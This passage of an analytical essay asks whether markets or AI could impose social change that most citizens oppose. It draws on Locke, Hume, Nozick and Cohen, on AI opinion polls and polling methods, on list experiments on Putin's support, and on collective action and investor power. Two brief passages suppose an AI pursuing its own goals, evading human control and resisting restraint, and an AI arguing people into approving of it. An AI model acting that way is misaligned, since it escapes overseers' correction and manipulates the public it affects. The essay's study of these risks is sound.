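# Could an AI or an economic system impose large social change that most citizens say they do not want?

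## What the question asks

Political philosophers have long asked whether a society can change against the stated wishes of most of its members, and economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have done so more recently. The question here is whether a coordinating system could cause such a change over decades. A coordinating system is an arrangement, such as a market or a network of AI systems, that directs many people's actions without those people agreeing on a common plan. For example, buyers and sellers can move an industry from one country to another without anyone having proposed the move.

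AI is a current example, since most American adults say it is advancing too quickly, yet most use it in some form and its use is growing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 63% said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from late September, when 64% said "too quickly" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the Pew survey, 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, up from 33% in 2024 on a slightly different question.

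Whether anyone is imposing AI on Americans depends on which people one counts, what the pollster asked, how long a period one looks at, and what people could have done to stop it.

A majority is always a majority of some group, and someone has to choose the group. The Scottish philosopher David Hume believed that classical Athens was the most extensive democracy in history. Yet in *Of the Original Contract* he estimated that, counting women, slaves and foreigners, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey any Athenian law had voted for it. Pew's sample leaves out everyone outside the United States, as well as children, who will live longest with the effects of AI.

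The wording matters just as much. A person who says "too quickly" may want a slower rollout, a ban, or only a chance to complain. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% called AI bad for society while 50% called it good for themselves. Whether a clear majority appears to oppose AI therefore depends on which question is used.

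A change that looks imposed at first can also come to have a contented public, because people get used to what they once resented. Hume described how a nation obeys a new ruling family out of fear, seeing them as usurpers, and over the years comes to regard them as its lawful princes. Part of the explanation is that the public no longer consists of the same people. The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* that a father's promise cannot bind his son, so a change that takes forty years cannot rest entirely on what the people who were adults when it began agreed to or refused.

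The question also asks whether citizens have the means to stop a change they don't want. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks on his local interstate, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He may be right, or he may be underestimating what voters can do when enough of them care, and a survey of his opinions can't establish which.

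### Consent and going along

Consent can mean several things. *Stated consent* is agreement or refusal that people express when asked, in a vote, a referendum or a survey. *Tacit consent* is agreement that an observer infers from conduct, such as staying in a country or using a product. In the AI case, the 63% is a mild stated refusal, but the rising number of users looks like tacit agreement.

*Hypothetical consent* is agreement that people would give under better conditions, for instance if they knew more or had time to think. Deliberative polls come closest to measuring it. Organisers question a sample of citizens, let them study and discuss the issue, and then question them again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) observe in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that even these polls capture a hypothetical public will, not the actual one. They favour using such tools to help a public understand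 itself, and warn against making the results binding. Their caution seems right, since hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to claim on behalf of other people, who never get the chance to deny it.

*Acquiescence* is going along with a change one opposes because resisting demands too much or seems useless. From the outside, it looks the same as tacit consent. Usage statistics count both an employee who enjoys working with a chatbot and one who uses it because the boss expects it. There is some evidence that people who use AI do not necessarily approve of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults that summer, 63% of the heaviest users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users.

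Finally, *imposed change* is change that a majority opposes, tries to stop by the means open to it, and cannot stop. A change that nobody chose does not count as imposed if few people mind it, and neither does one that people grumbled about but accepted. These figures alone do not show that AI is an imposed change. They show unease about its speed, which is weaker than opposition to AI itself, and they include no record of a majority trying and failing to stop it.

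The definition is strict enough to exclude some cases that most people would call imposition. Hume explained how a usurper can hold down a people who would nearly all like to be rid of him. He stops them from assembling or learning one another's intentions, so each stays quiet, and only their ignorance of each other keeps him safe. Since nobody tries to resist, this counts as acquiescence under the definition. But when people had no way to find out that others agreed with them, the lack of resistance is weak evidence that they accepted the change.

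### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Locke had to infer a lot from the fact that people stay somewhere or keep using something. He held that only a person's own consent can subject him to political power, but hardly anyone has ever explicitly promised to obey a government. He therefore argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land, taking a lodging for a week, or "barely travelling freely on the highway".

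Locke also limited this argument. The obligation lasts only as long as the enjoyment, so a landowner who has given only tacit consent may sell his land and join another commonwealth, or found a new one on empty land. Tacit consent makes a person subject to the laws but not a member of the society, because membership requires an express promise.

Locke argued that when people form a community, each of them agrees to accept whatever the majority decides, because unanimity is next to impossible and a community that required it would dissolve at once. An outvoted minority has therefore consented indirectly. But this argument doesn't justify a change that the majority opposes, so anyone defending such a change on Locke's terms has to rely on his claim that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory or even traveling on its highways.

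Hume replied that implied consent makes sense only where a person imagines that the matter depends on his choice. People born under an established government think instead that they owe it obedience by birth. Most of them also cannot leave. A poor peasant or artisan knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared saying that he freely chooses to stay with saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

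A person can consent even when refusing would have terrible consequences. A patient who agrees to surgery because the alternative is death, for example, has still agreed. Hume's passenger differs because he never chose to board and also cannot leave. Hume did accept one fairly genuine kind of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws. Together, his examples provide a usable test. Conduct is evidence of consent to the extent that the person knew what he was getting into, had a tolerable alternative, and believed that the choice was his.

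Uses of AI fall at many points on this scale. Someone who compares three chatbots and pays for one has chosen it, as the settler did. Someone who looks up a recipe and finds an AI summary above the results did not ask for it, but can easily avoid it by scrolling past or changing search engines. In a Pew Research Center survey, 38% of employed adults said they use chatbots for tasks at work. Where they fall on the scale depends on what would happen if they declined, which the survey figure doesn't measure.

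### Agreeing to each step

Living somewhere is at best a silent form of agreement. In a market, people agree openly by paying, but only to small parts of the eventual outcome. A customer who buys from an online shop has agreed to that purchase, but it is an open question whether she has also agreed to high-street shops closing when many people do the same.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gave the best-known argument that people's agreement to each transaction is enough to make the overall result just. He starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader considers just, called D1. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. Over a season, a million people gladly pay to watch him, so he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. This new distribution is D2. If D1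 was just, and people moved from it to D2 voluntarily, Nozick asked, isn't D2 also just?

The argument has three premises. The fans were entitled to their money under D1, by stipulation. That entitlement includes the freedom to give the money to Chamberlain. Nobody else lost anything, because people who don't care about basketball have the same shares as before, as Essential Scholars (2023), a series from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, summarises the point. Nozick concludes that D2 needs no further approval from anyone. To keep D1 in place, a government would have to forbid people from using their resources as they choose, or keep undoing the results. Nozick was writing about the justice of distributions, but the reasoning carries over. If it is sound, no change that consists entirely of voluntary purchases can wrong the public, even if most people later say in polls that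 they don't want it.

G. A. Cohen disputed the third premise in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (2009, first published in 1977). The people who stayed at home keep the same number of dollars, but what a person can do with his dollars depends on what other people have. A very rich neighbour can outbid him and acquire power over him. The million transactions therefore changed the position of the people who stayed at home, who were not parties to any of them and did not agree to the change.

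Cohen also questioned Nozick's assumption that a fan willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play is willing for Chamberlain to have the money, with everything that follows when a million others pay too. A fan might value living among rough equals more than basketball and still buy a ticket, because staying away would mean missing the game and would reduce Chamberlain's income by only one part in a million. This is a *collective action problem*, in which each person's best choice produces a result that most or all of them like less than an available alternative. Philosophy, et cetera (2005), a philosophy blog, spells out the remedy Cohen had in mind, a tax that voters authorise to keep differences in wealth within limits. People could then trade as they liked without each trade eroding something they cared about.

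One difficulty with the reply is that nearly every exchange affects somebody who did not agree to it. If any effect at all gave outsiders a veto, nobody could sell a house, so Cohen's side needs to explain which effects are large enough to matter. Philosophers still argue over this. Rodgers and Rodgers (2017), for example, defend Nozick in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* against the philosopher Gordon Barnes's charge that the argument neglects practical, empirical questions about justice in the real world. The blog raises a further difficulty. If the fans care more about basketball than about equality, they have no complaint about D2, and only the people who stayed at home can object.

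Cohen is right, though, on the narrow point that people can consent to each step without consenting to the result. But that does not make the result an imposition. If the same fans would reject the tax in a vote, they have knowingly accepted D2. If they vote for the tax and never get it, D2 starts to look imposed on them.

### Who or what would be doing the imposing

Nobody in the Chamberlain story, including Chamberlain, aims at inequality. It is a *process nobody directs*, and the economist Robin Hanson sees most technological change the same way. His Overcoming Bias blog post *No One Rules The World* argues that new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough. An undirected process can still produce imposed change in the strict sense, if a majority tries to stop it and fails. But there is nobody in charge to petition or overthrow, so the people who dislike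 the outcome have to agree on a rule and hold one another to it.

A *small group using a system* is a more familiar opponent. Hume describes a usurper who, with an army or a faction behind him, rules a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. His opponents have a particular person to remove, and even those who helped him take power may want him to fall. He depends on their cooperation, which they might withdraw, so it matters a great deal whether a machine could do their work instead.

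The remaining possibility is a *system with aims of its own*, an AI that pursues goals other than those its makers and users gave it. The Los Angeles Times story describes the risk of powerful models evading human control as a growing concern that was once confined to science fiction. If such a system existed, both of the remedies above might fail, because its owners might be unable to stop it and, unlike a market, it could respond to attempts to restrain it.

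Real cases will mix these. The heads of AI companies look like a small group directing a technology, yet some of them, according to the same story, are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Competition may be pushing them to keep building, as it pushes everyone else, or they may just find it convenient to call for a slowdown while they build. Different evidence is needed to test each explanation, and proof that companies profit from a change does not show that they could have stopped it.

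### Whether it could happen and whether it would be wrong

None of this settles whether overriding a majority is wrong. Constitutional rights exist partly to do that. A court that orders a state to extend equal rights to an unpopular group may impose a change in the sense defined above, and many people who value democracy would applaud. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, from a Harvard course on justice, points out that Locke relied on majorities but also wanted limited government. Hume went further in separating fact from right. He called the people's consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but said it had very seldom existed, so some other foundation must also be possible.

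The same separation applies to the dispute over Chamberlain. If most citizens came to oppose D2, voted for a tax to reverse it, and lost because the constitution protects contracts and property, Nozick and Cohen could agree on all of these facts. Nozick would say the constitution had stopped a majority from taking what belongs to someone else, while Cohen would say the rules had prevented a people from keeping the kind of society they want.

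## How consent is measured and what would show it is missing

Researchers infer what a society wants from votes, survey answers and behaviour. Any of these can make people look content when they are not, or opposed to something they would choose to keep. Suppose shops in a country gradually stop accepting cash, although most citizens say they want to keep it. To find out whether citizens have accepted the change, a researcher could study election results, wait for a referendum, run a poll or count card payments, and each method might give a different answer.

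Revel and Pénigaud think no procedure could fully settle such a disagreement, because a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures people use to find it. They compare a procedure's results to a compass, which shows a direction without fixing a route. Some procedures are still better than others for a given purpose, and it helps to know how each one can fail.

### Elections and referendums

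An election counts how many voters chose each candidate or party on the ballot. Because the ballot is secret, voters can ignore what their neighbours, employers and government want them to think. But an election is a poor measure of opinion about a single change, because each party offers many policies. A voter may want to keep cash but support a party that wants to abolish it, because she agrees with that party about hospitals. If the party wins, its leaders can claim that the country voted for a cashless economy, even if most of their own voters opposed it. Sometimes all the serious parties support a change, so a vote for any of them cannot express opposition to it.

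A referendum lets people vote on a single issue, but whoever writes the question decides what they can refuse. In 1999, Australians voted on whether to become a republic with a president appointed by parliament. About 55% voted no, and the country kept its monarch. Some of the no voters wanted a republic and objected only because they wanted to elect the president themselves. The result therefore showed that a majority rejected the proposed republic, but not how many people preferred the monarchy.

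Consent is also hard to measure when a change takes decades. In an early referendum on going cashless, people would be voting on an economy they have never lived in. Thirty years later, when shops have thrown out their tills and banks have closed their cash machines, most voters might choose to keep the cashless economy only because going back would be expensive, even if they wished the change had never happened.

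### Opinion polls

Pollsters can ask about a single issue as often as they like. Since the early 1930s they have relied on random samples. This method assumes what Revel and Pénigaud call the *microcosm hypothesis*, that the opinions in a perfectly random sample match those of the whole population within a margin of error. For 1,600 respondents, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Real samples are never perfectly random, so pollsters give extra weight to answers from groups that tend not to respond.

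The wording of questions causes larger errors. In an experiment that the American researcher Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of respondents said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, while only 46% of a similar sample said it should forbid them. The two policies are the same, but "forbid" sounds harsher. This is a reason for care with any survey about restricting a technology such as AI, since the choice of verb can determine whether the survey finds a majority in favor.

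*Acquiescence bias* is the tendency to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out. It can produce majorities for two contradictory statements. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a matching sample agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Pollsters can avoid much of the problem by asking respondents to choose between the two statements.

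Some survey answers may not reflect opinions at all. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He concluded that many people had no real opinion on these questions and made up an answer on the spot. The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same instability in people with steady opinions, since someone near the middle may lean one way in one interview and the other way in the next.

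On either account, a single poll is weak evidence that people firmly oppose a change, and repeated interviews with the same people are much better evidence. Unstable answers are probably less of a problem when the change affects daily life. In Converse's study, one of the questions with the least stable answers was whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and most people have firmer views about the cash they carry than about that question.

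Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced, test whether people keep an opinion after hearing more information and arguments. If opposition to a cashless economy fell from 60% to 35% after a weekend of discussion, the original majority must have depended partly on people not having considered some of those facts or arguments. If it stayed at 60%, ignorance would be a poor explanation for the opposition. But the organisers choose the briefing materials and the options, so participants who come to favour an unlisted option can't record that preference.

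Newer online tools such as Polis let participants write their own statements and rate one another's instead of choosing from fixed options. According to Revel and Pénigaud, the software selects statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. This helps find a compromise, but it can't establish what a majority wants. A demand that 60% of the public supports may score badly if nearly all its supporters come from one political camp.

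### What people do

Banks in the cashless country might report that customers make 95% of their purchases by card. Wording and politeness can't affect payment records, because nobody is answering a question. The records show what people chose from the options they had. When a customer pays by card in a shop that refuses cash, her payment shows that she wants the groceries, but not whether she would rather live in a country where shops took both cash and cards. To learn that, researchers have to offer her a choice that would apply to everyone at once, as some have done with students and social media.

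Usage data can tell us more about consent when we know the order of events. If most customers switched to cards while every shop still accepted cash, they turned down a tolerable alternative, so Hume's objection to inferring consent from conduct has little force. The objection is much stronger if customers switched only after shops stopped accepting cash.

### Opposition that people hide

Polls also depend on people being willing to say what they think. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* in 1987 for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social or political pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody, including their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described the country as an island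 of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the opposition from exile, said publicly that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive.

In Kuran's model, political positions run from 0, which the government favours, to 1, which the opposition favours. Each person has a private preference *x*, the position he would take in a secret ballot, and must choose which side to support in public. He gains more reputation from joining a larger camp and loses more integrity the further that camp's position is from *x*. He ignores his own effect on the outcome, because one person among millions has almost none. If he expects a share *S* of people to support the opposition, siding with the government is worth *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*) to him, and siding with the opposition is worth *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*). Here *f* and *F* are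 the reputational benefits of belonging to a camp of a given size, and *N* is the comfort of speaking honestly.

In the simplest case, all of these benefits rise one for one. Supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *x*, and he changes sides once *S* exceeds 1 − *x*. Someone with an *x* of 0.8, who strongly favours change, looks like a loyal citizen until 20% of the population openly opposes the government. Someone with an *x* of 0.3, who rather likes the government, does so until 70% openly opposes it. Kuran used these differing thresholds to explain why the Shah's supporters did not all desert him at once as his fall became likely. Those who privately preferred him most stayed longest because they had the most to lose by pretending otherwise.

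The point at which a person switches is their threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already applied this idea to riots. He observed that joining a riot becomes safer as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one participant, and that people differ in how much safety they need before they join.

Kuran illustrated the consequences with ten people whose thresholds for protesting are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 protests regardless of what others do, so 10% of the population is on the street. Nobody else will join until 20% are there, so the protest stops at one person. If a policeman then insults one of the two people with a threshold of 20, and her threshold drops to 10, she joins and brings the total to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, making it 30%, followed by the person with a threshold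 of 30, and so on up to the person with a threshold of 80. Nine people are now protesting, and only the person with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

A small change in one person's mood has increased the number of protesters from one to nine. A visitor the day before would have seen nine citizens who seemed content and one who seemed eccentric, though the society was much closer to revolt than it looked.

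Some quiet societies are stable even when many people in them are unhappy. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) compares two groups of ten people, where each person's threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before they join. In one group the thresholds run from 0 to 9, so each new protester brings in one more until everyone has joined. In the other, five people join, but the remaining five are each waiting for nine, so the protest stops growing at five. Whether a protest spreads depends on the gaps between thresholds as well as on their average. Outsiders cannot see those gaps, and people may not know their own thresholds until a protest is under way.

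Protests can also overstate private opposition. If the ten people in Kuran's example follow the rule above (threshold = 1 − *x*), only five privately lean towards the opposition and one is exactly in the middle. Yet nine end up protesting, because staying at home becomes uncomfortable as more people join. Once a government has fallen, even people who liked it have a reason to claim they had always opposed it. Mass protest is still better evidence of opposition than silence is of consent.

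Protests also spread because people learn from them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of theories, describes a model in which a small protest can reveal deep discontent and grow explosively if it is larger than people expected, while a large one can collapse if it falls modestly short of expectations. Kuran's later article on the fall of communism in eastern Europe, *Now out of Never* (2011, first published in 1991), combines pressure and information: East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, and so misled one another about the chances of an uprising.

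The weakness of Kuran's theory is that it fits almost any history. It can attribute a revolution to thresholds that were close together and the absence of one to a gap between them. Kuran accepted that his theory could not predict when a revolution would come, and said that a theory that could do so reliably would refute him. Preference falsification is therefore a reason to doubt apparent consent to a social change, but anyone who claims that a hidden majority opposes it still has to produce evidence.

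### Counting opinions without exposing anyone

A *list experiment* is one way to look for such evidence. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees four ordinary statements, and the treatment group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose the control group averages 2.1 and the treatment group 2.7. Because the division was random, the two groups should agree with the ordinary statements equally often, so the 60 extra agreements per 100 people must come from the sensitive one. This means about 60% of people hold the sensitive view, although the researchers usually can't tell whether any particular respondent does.

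The method also works when people hide their views out of embarrassment rather than fear. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* describes an American example in which respondents counted how many items on a list would make them angry. In the South, people whose list included a black family moving in next door averaged 2.37 items, while the control group, whose list left that item out, averaged 1.95. The difference of 0.42 implies that about 42% would have been angry about it.

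*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Russians who told pollsters they supported President Vladimir Putin were telling the truth, and found that most of his support appeared sincere. The researchers ran list experiments in early 2015, with about 1,600 respondents in each round. The control group saw the names of three other Russian politicians and said how many they supported. The treatment group did the same for a list that also included Putin. In January the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did, a difference small enough to be chance. With past leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) on the list instead of the other politicians, the estimate was 79%.

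The same researchers tried again in 2020 and 2021, around the time the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned and arrested, and got a very different result. In March 2021, 63% said directly that they supported Putin, but the list experiment put his support at 40%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than a third of his apparent supporters were pretending.

But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022), in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, had also used list experiments to measure support for politicians whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, including Fidel Castro, Leonid Brezhnev (the Soviet leader who died in 1982) and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate.

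| Person, and month in 2021 | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin (March) | 63% | 40% |
| Castro (March) | 56% | 34% |
| Brezhnev (June) | 61% | 39% |
| Grudinin (June) | 30% | 18% |
| Navalny (March) | 22% | 23% |

It is unlikely that a fifth of Russians were falsely claiming to admire Brezhnev, so Frye and colleagues suspected *artificial deflation*, a tendency for respondents to undercount more as the list gets longer. If this affected every name equally, Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, and the direct question understated Navalny's support. The deflation may also differ from one politician to another, in which case these lists can't establish anyone's popularity. Using further data up to mid-2022, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* that the list results, taken at face value,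 still put Putin 10 to 20 points below the polls. On balance, they thought the evidence was consistent with the polls being roughly right.

List experiments are also imprecise. In March 2021 the range of uncertainty around the list estimate was about four times as wide as that around the direct answer, and matching the direct question's precision would have taken roughly sixteen times as many respondents. The method also fails to protect some people. Someone who supports none of the four politicians has to answer "zero", which reveals that he doesn't support Putin, so he may say "one" instead. Finally, interviewers recorded answers on paper in 2015 and on tablets in 2020 and 2021, and the researchers could not say whether this had contributed to the change.

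The episode is a warning for anyone looking for a silent majority against a social change. Without the lists about Castro and Brezhnev, the researchers would have had what looked like strong statistical evidence that much of Putin's support was fake.

### Tests for imposed change

Six tests can help to decide whether a real change was imposed or whether people have, on the whole, accepted it.

The opposition should persist when the wording changes and when people learn more. In the cashless country, a majority should want to keep cash whether pollsters ask about "allowing" shops to refuse it or "requiring" them to take it. Researchers need several differently worded polls, repeated interviews with the same people, and ideally a deliberative poll. Where speaking openly is risky, they should add list experiments, with checks like the one on Brezhnev. Together these rule out a majority that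 exists only because of how the question was worded or because people had never thought about the matter. No such polls exist for changes before the 1930s, so historians have to rely on votes, petitions and riots.

Evidence that consent is missing should also show that people would remove the change for everyone, because many people complain about things they would hate to lose, such as cars and mobile phones. For example, a survey can ask respondents whether they would restore cash in every shop if that also meant longer queues and slightly higher prices. An experiment in which the answer has real consequences is better, because survey respondents can be nostalgic without giving anything up. If most people would remove the change, it is implausible that they are only complaining about something they value.

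Widespread use of something people say they dislike might mean that they don't dislike it very much. To rule this out, researchers need to know what happens to people who refuse it while others adopt it. They could compare people who gave up payment cards with similar people who kept them, and measure the time, money and opportunities lost by those who gave them up. A person who only misses the convenience of tapping a card has given up a benefit. But if she can no longer buy bread in a shop that used to serve her, other people's use of cards has left her worse off than before the change began. Only this second kind of loss suggests that people use cards because they have to.

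By definition, a change is imposed only if people made political attempts to stop it. The evidence for such attempts is bills, petitions, lawsuits, referendums and party programmes, along with what became of them. A record of attempts rules out indifference. If three governments promised to protect cash and none managed it, the case for imposition is much stronger than if nobody had raised the subject. But a lack of recorded attempts is ambiguous. In a country with free speech and secret ballots, it suggests that people didn't care enough to act or thought it hopeless. Where people can't safely find out what others think, as with the subjects of Hume's usurper, it suggests very little.

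When such attempts fail, the majority may have wanted something else more. Voters might want to keep cash but want low bank charges even more, and a government that dropped its cash law to keep charges down would then be following the majority. Researchers can look for this by asking people to choose between packages of policies, such as cash with higher charges or no cash with lower ones, and by checking which issues decided their votes. Income and security are the obvious candidates for a stronger wish. Researchers can almost always think of one after the event, so they should name it and measure it before using it to explain the failure. They should also ask whether the two wishes had to conflict. If the banks raised charges to punish the cash law, the voters' choice of lower charges would be poor evidence that they had accepted its repeal.

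Consent is hardest to judge when the public comes to approve of a change it first opposed. Suppose 70% opposed the cashless economy at the start and 70% approve of it thirty years later. People may have found that they liked it, or the change itself may have produced the approval, for instance because card companies paid for the advertising and the school lessons about money. Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes how this can happen without propaganda. Parents who dislike an institution keep quiet about it, so their children never hear the objections and sincerely support it because they can't imagine an alternative.

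Apparent popularity can have a similar effect. When researchers in 2020 and 2021 led Russians to see Putin's ratings as relatively low, support for him fell, and a list experiment suggested that some people had really changed their minds. This is more worrying with an AI system that can argue people into approving of it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare regions or age groups that encountered the change at different times or had different exposure to its promoters. If approval rises just as much among people the promoters never reached, the promoters probably did not cause it. If approval disappears when people hear the case against the change, it was never very secure. Every society shapes what its children want, and an opinion is not worthless just because it has causes. But evidence that people came to approve of the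 change because the system hid the alternatives from them would count against that approval.

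## How markets and voting rules can defeat a majority

Many people would assume that a change can't happen if most citizens firmly oppose it by every one of these tests. Robin Hanson kept hearing this assumption when he gave talks about *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains. He recalls on Overcoming Bias that listeners told him most people today would say no to such a future, and asked how it could then come about.

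Hanson thinks these listeners picture social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. When he asked what would enforce the average, the most common answer was revolution. But revolutions are rare and often fail, and majorities already dislike many features of the world. His own explanation is that coordination is hard. People find it easier to pursue their own ends locally, and the combined result can be one most of them dislike. To act together they need large organisations, which he calls "often weak, random, expensive, and out of control". He suspects that people overlook these obstacles when they think about the distant future, because they picture it in less detail and feel surer of their theories about it.

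Hanson claims that technology has mostly arrived whenever someone wanted it enough. That allows for exceptions, but he doesn't say how many there are. In 1978, for instance, Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station, and it never opened. A country with elections has at least one way to coordinate, so Hanson's argument is incomplete unless he explains why voters usually don't use it.

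### A hundred wood stoves

A village has 100 households, each deciding whether to buy a wood stove. A stove is worth 3 to its owner, net of its price, but its smoke makes every other household worse off by 0.05. If *k* other households have stoves, a household gets 3 − 0.05*k* with a stove and −0.05*k* without one. Buying a stove leaves it better off by 3 whatever the others do, so every household buys one. Each then breathes smoke from 99 other stoves and gets 3 − 4.95 = −1.95, which is worse than the 0 it started with. If one household refused to buy, it would get −4.95.

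This is a collective action problem like the one facing Chamberlain's fans, but the village could solve it by holding a vote. Banning the stoves would return every household to 0, so all 100 would vote for the ban. A society would therefore stay at −1.95 only if its politics failed as well.

Delaying a vote can defeat a majority. When between 51 and 60 households have stoves, the owners are a majority and each is still slightly better off than at the start. If they judged only by their present position, they would vote down a ban. By the time everyone has a stove and regrets it, they may have thrown out their old heating. Suppose replacing it would cost each household 2. A ban would then leave everyone at −2, slightly worse than the −1.95 they have with stoves, so all 100 households would vote against a ban they would all have supported at the start.

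The economist Brian Arthur called a related effect *lock-in*. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarises how an inferior product that most people use can be more useful to each of them than a better one, because people have learned to use it, others use it too, and large-scale production has made it cheap. In a product market trap, people can also keep buying something they wish did not exist, because going without it is worse when others have it.

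Somebody also has to organise the vote. Suppose a campaign would cost the organiser 10 in time and money. The ban is worth 195 to the village but only 1.95 to each household, so no household will run the campaign alone. The economist Mancur Olson argued that this problem grows with the size of the group, and that large groups need some form of compulsion to make members contribute. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, replied that real people deal with one another repeatedly, talk, and favour those who reciprocate.

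A hundred villagers who know one another would probably manage to share the cost of organising a campaign. Millions of strangers would find it harder, but in a democracy they may not have to, because a politician who wants their votes has her own reason to pay for the campaign. The cost of organising therefore explains inaction better where elections are absent or uncompetitive than where rival parties are looking for popular causes.

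Hila applies the same reasoning to AI. People who hand work to an AI may each be adapting sensibly to their own circumstances while together lowering the standards of knowledge everyone relies on. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-person version of a collective action problem, and suggests that shared norms and institutional rules could prevent the worst result. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure whether, or how far, standards have fallen.

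### When investors hold back

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that the prospect of economic damage limits what any democracy with a market economy can do. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, sets out the argument of Lindblom's 1982 essay "The Market as Prison". Many kinds of reform automatically bring unemployment or a sluggish economy, because a government in a market society can't order people to invest or hire and has to make it worth their while. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, some employers would cut jobs and some owners would move their money abroad, without needing to coordinate or intending to punish anyone. Parties can foresee the damage, so they leave such reforms out of their programmes, and voters never get to choose them.

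Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, but he also observed that no democratic nation state had ever arisen without a market system.

If doubling the wage would really destroy a great many jobs, voters who give up the idea may simply want the jobs more. Farrelly largely reads Lindblom as describing this kind of trade-off between prosperity and popular control. But politicians have to act on what they expect investors to do, and Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* argues that these expectations matter as well as who actually controls investment. A threat that investors would never carry out could then stop a popular reform. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Jacob Wallenberg, Sweden's leading industrialist, warning before an election of a risk of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things". Wallenberg may have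 been right, but if a government changes course after such a warning, nobody learns whether the entrepreneurs would have left.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine when a government has to give way to owners of capital. They found that once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners of capital is compatible with continued private investment. But investment falls while investors expect such a policy and the government has not yet introduced it.

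A simplified example shows how both findings can be true. An owner has 100 in profit. She can take it out of her business and spend it now, or invest it and have 110 next year. Suppose the government already takes half of whatever owners withdraw to spend. She can then have 50 now or 55 next year. Waiting still brings her 10% more, so she has the same reason to invest as she would without the tax. The government can give its share to wage earners.

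If the tax will start next year, she can have 100 today or 55 next year, so she takes the money out. Even a 10% tax would change her mind, because it would leave her with 99 of the 110.

A government can reduce the problem by collecting a tax from the day of the announcement. But if a party campaigns on the tax for a year, or a parliament debates it for a year, owners get a year's notice. This sort of reform therefore causes a larger fall in investment under open democratic procedure than under a government that can act without warning. Voters also feel that fall before they receive anything from the tax, and if they remove the government in the meantime, they never see whether investment would have recovered.

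Some evidence suggests that governments respond to business investment. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank 1992) covers 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. When business investment was low, governments tended to reduce the tax burden on companies. During economic crises, they reduced it more and tended to cut personal income taxes too. This is what Lindblom's argument would predict, but governments also cut taxes in a slump because worried voters want them to, so the association can't show that the cuts went against what a majority wanted.

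Business also loses many political fights. According to *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper 2015), earlier research on the state's dependence on investors struggled to explain these losses. The threat of lower investment may therefore be why a particular popular reform failed, but showing this requires evidence that politicians feared losing investment and would otherwise have gone ahead with the reform.

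### When a ban stops at the border

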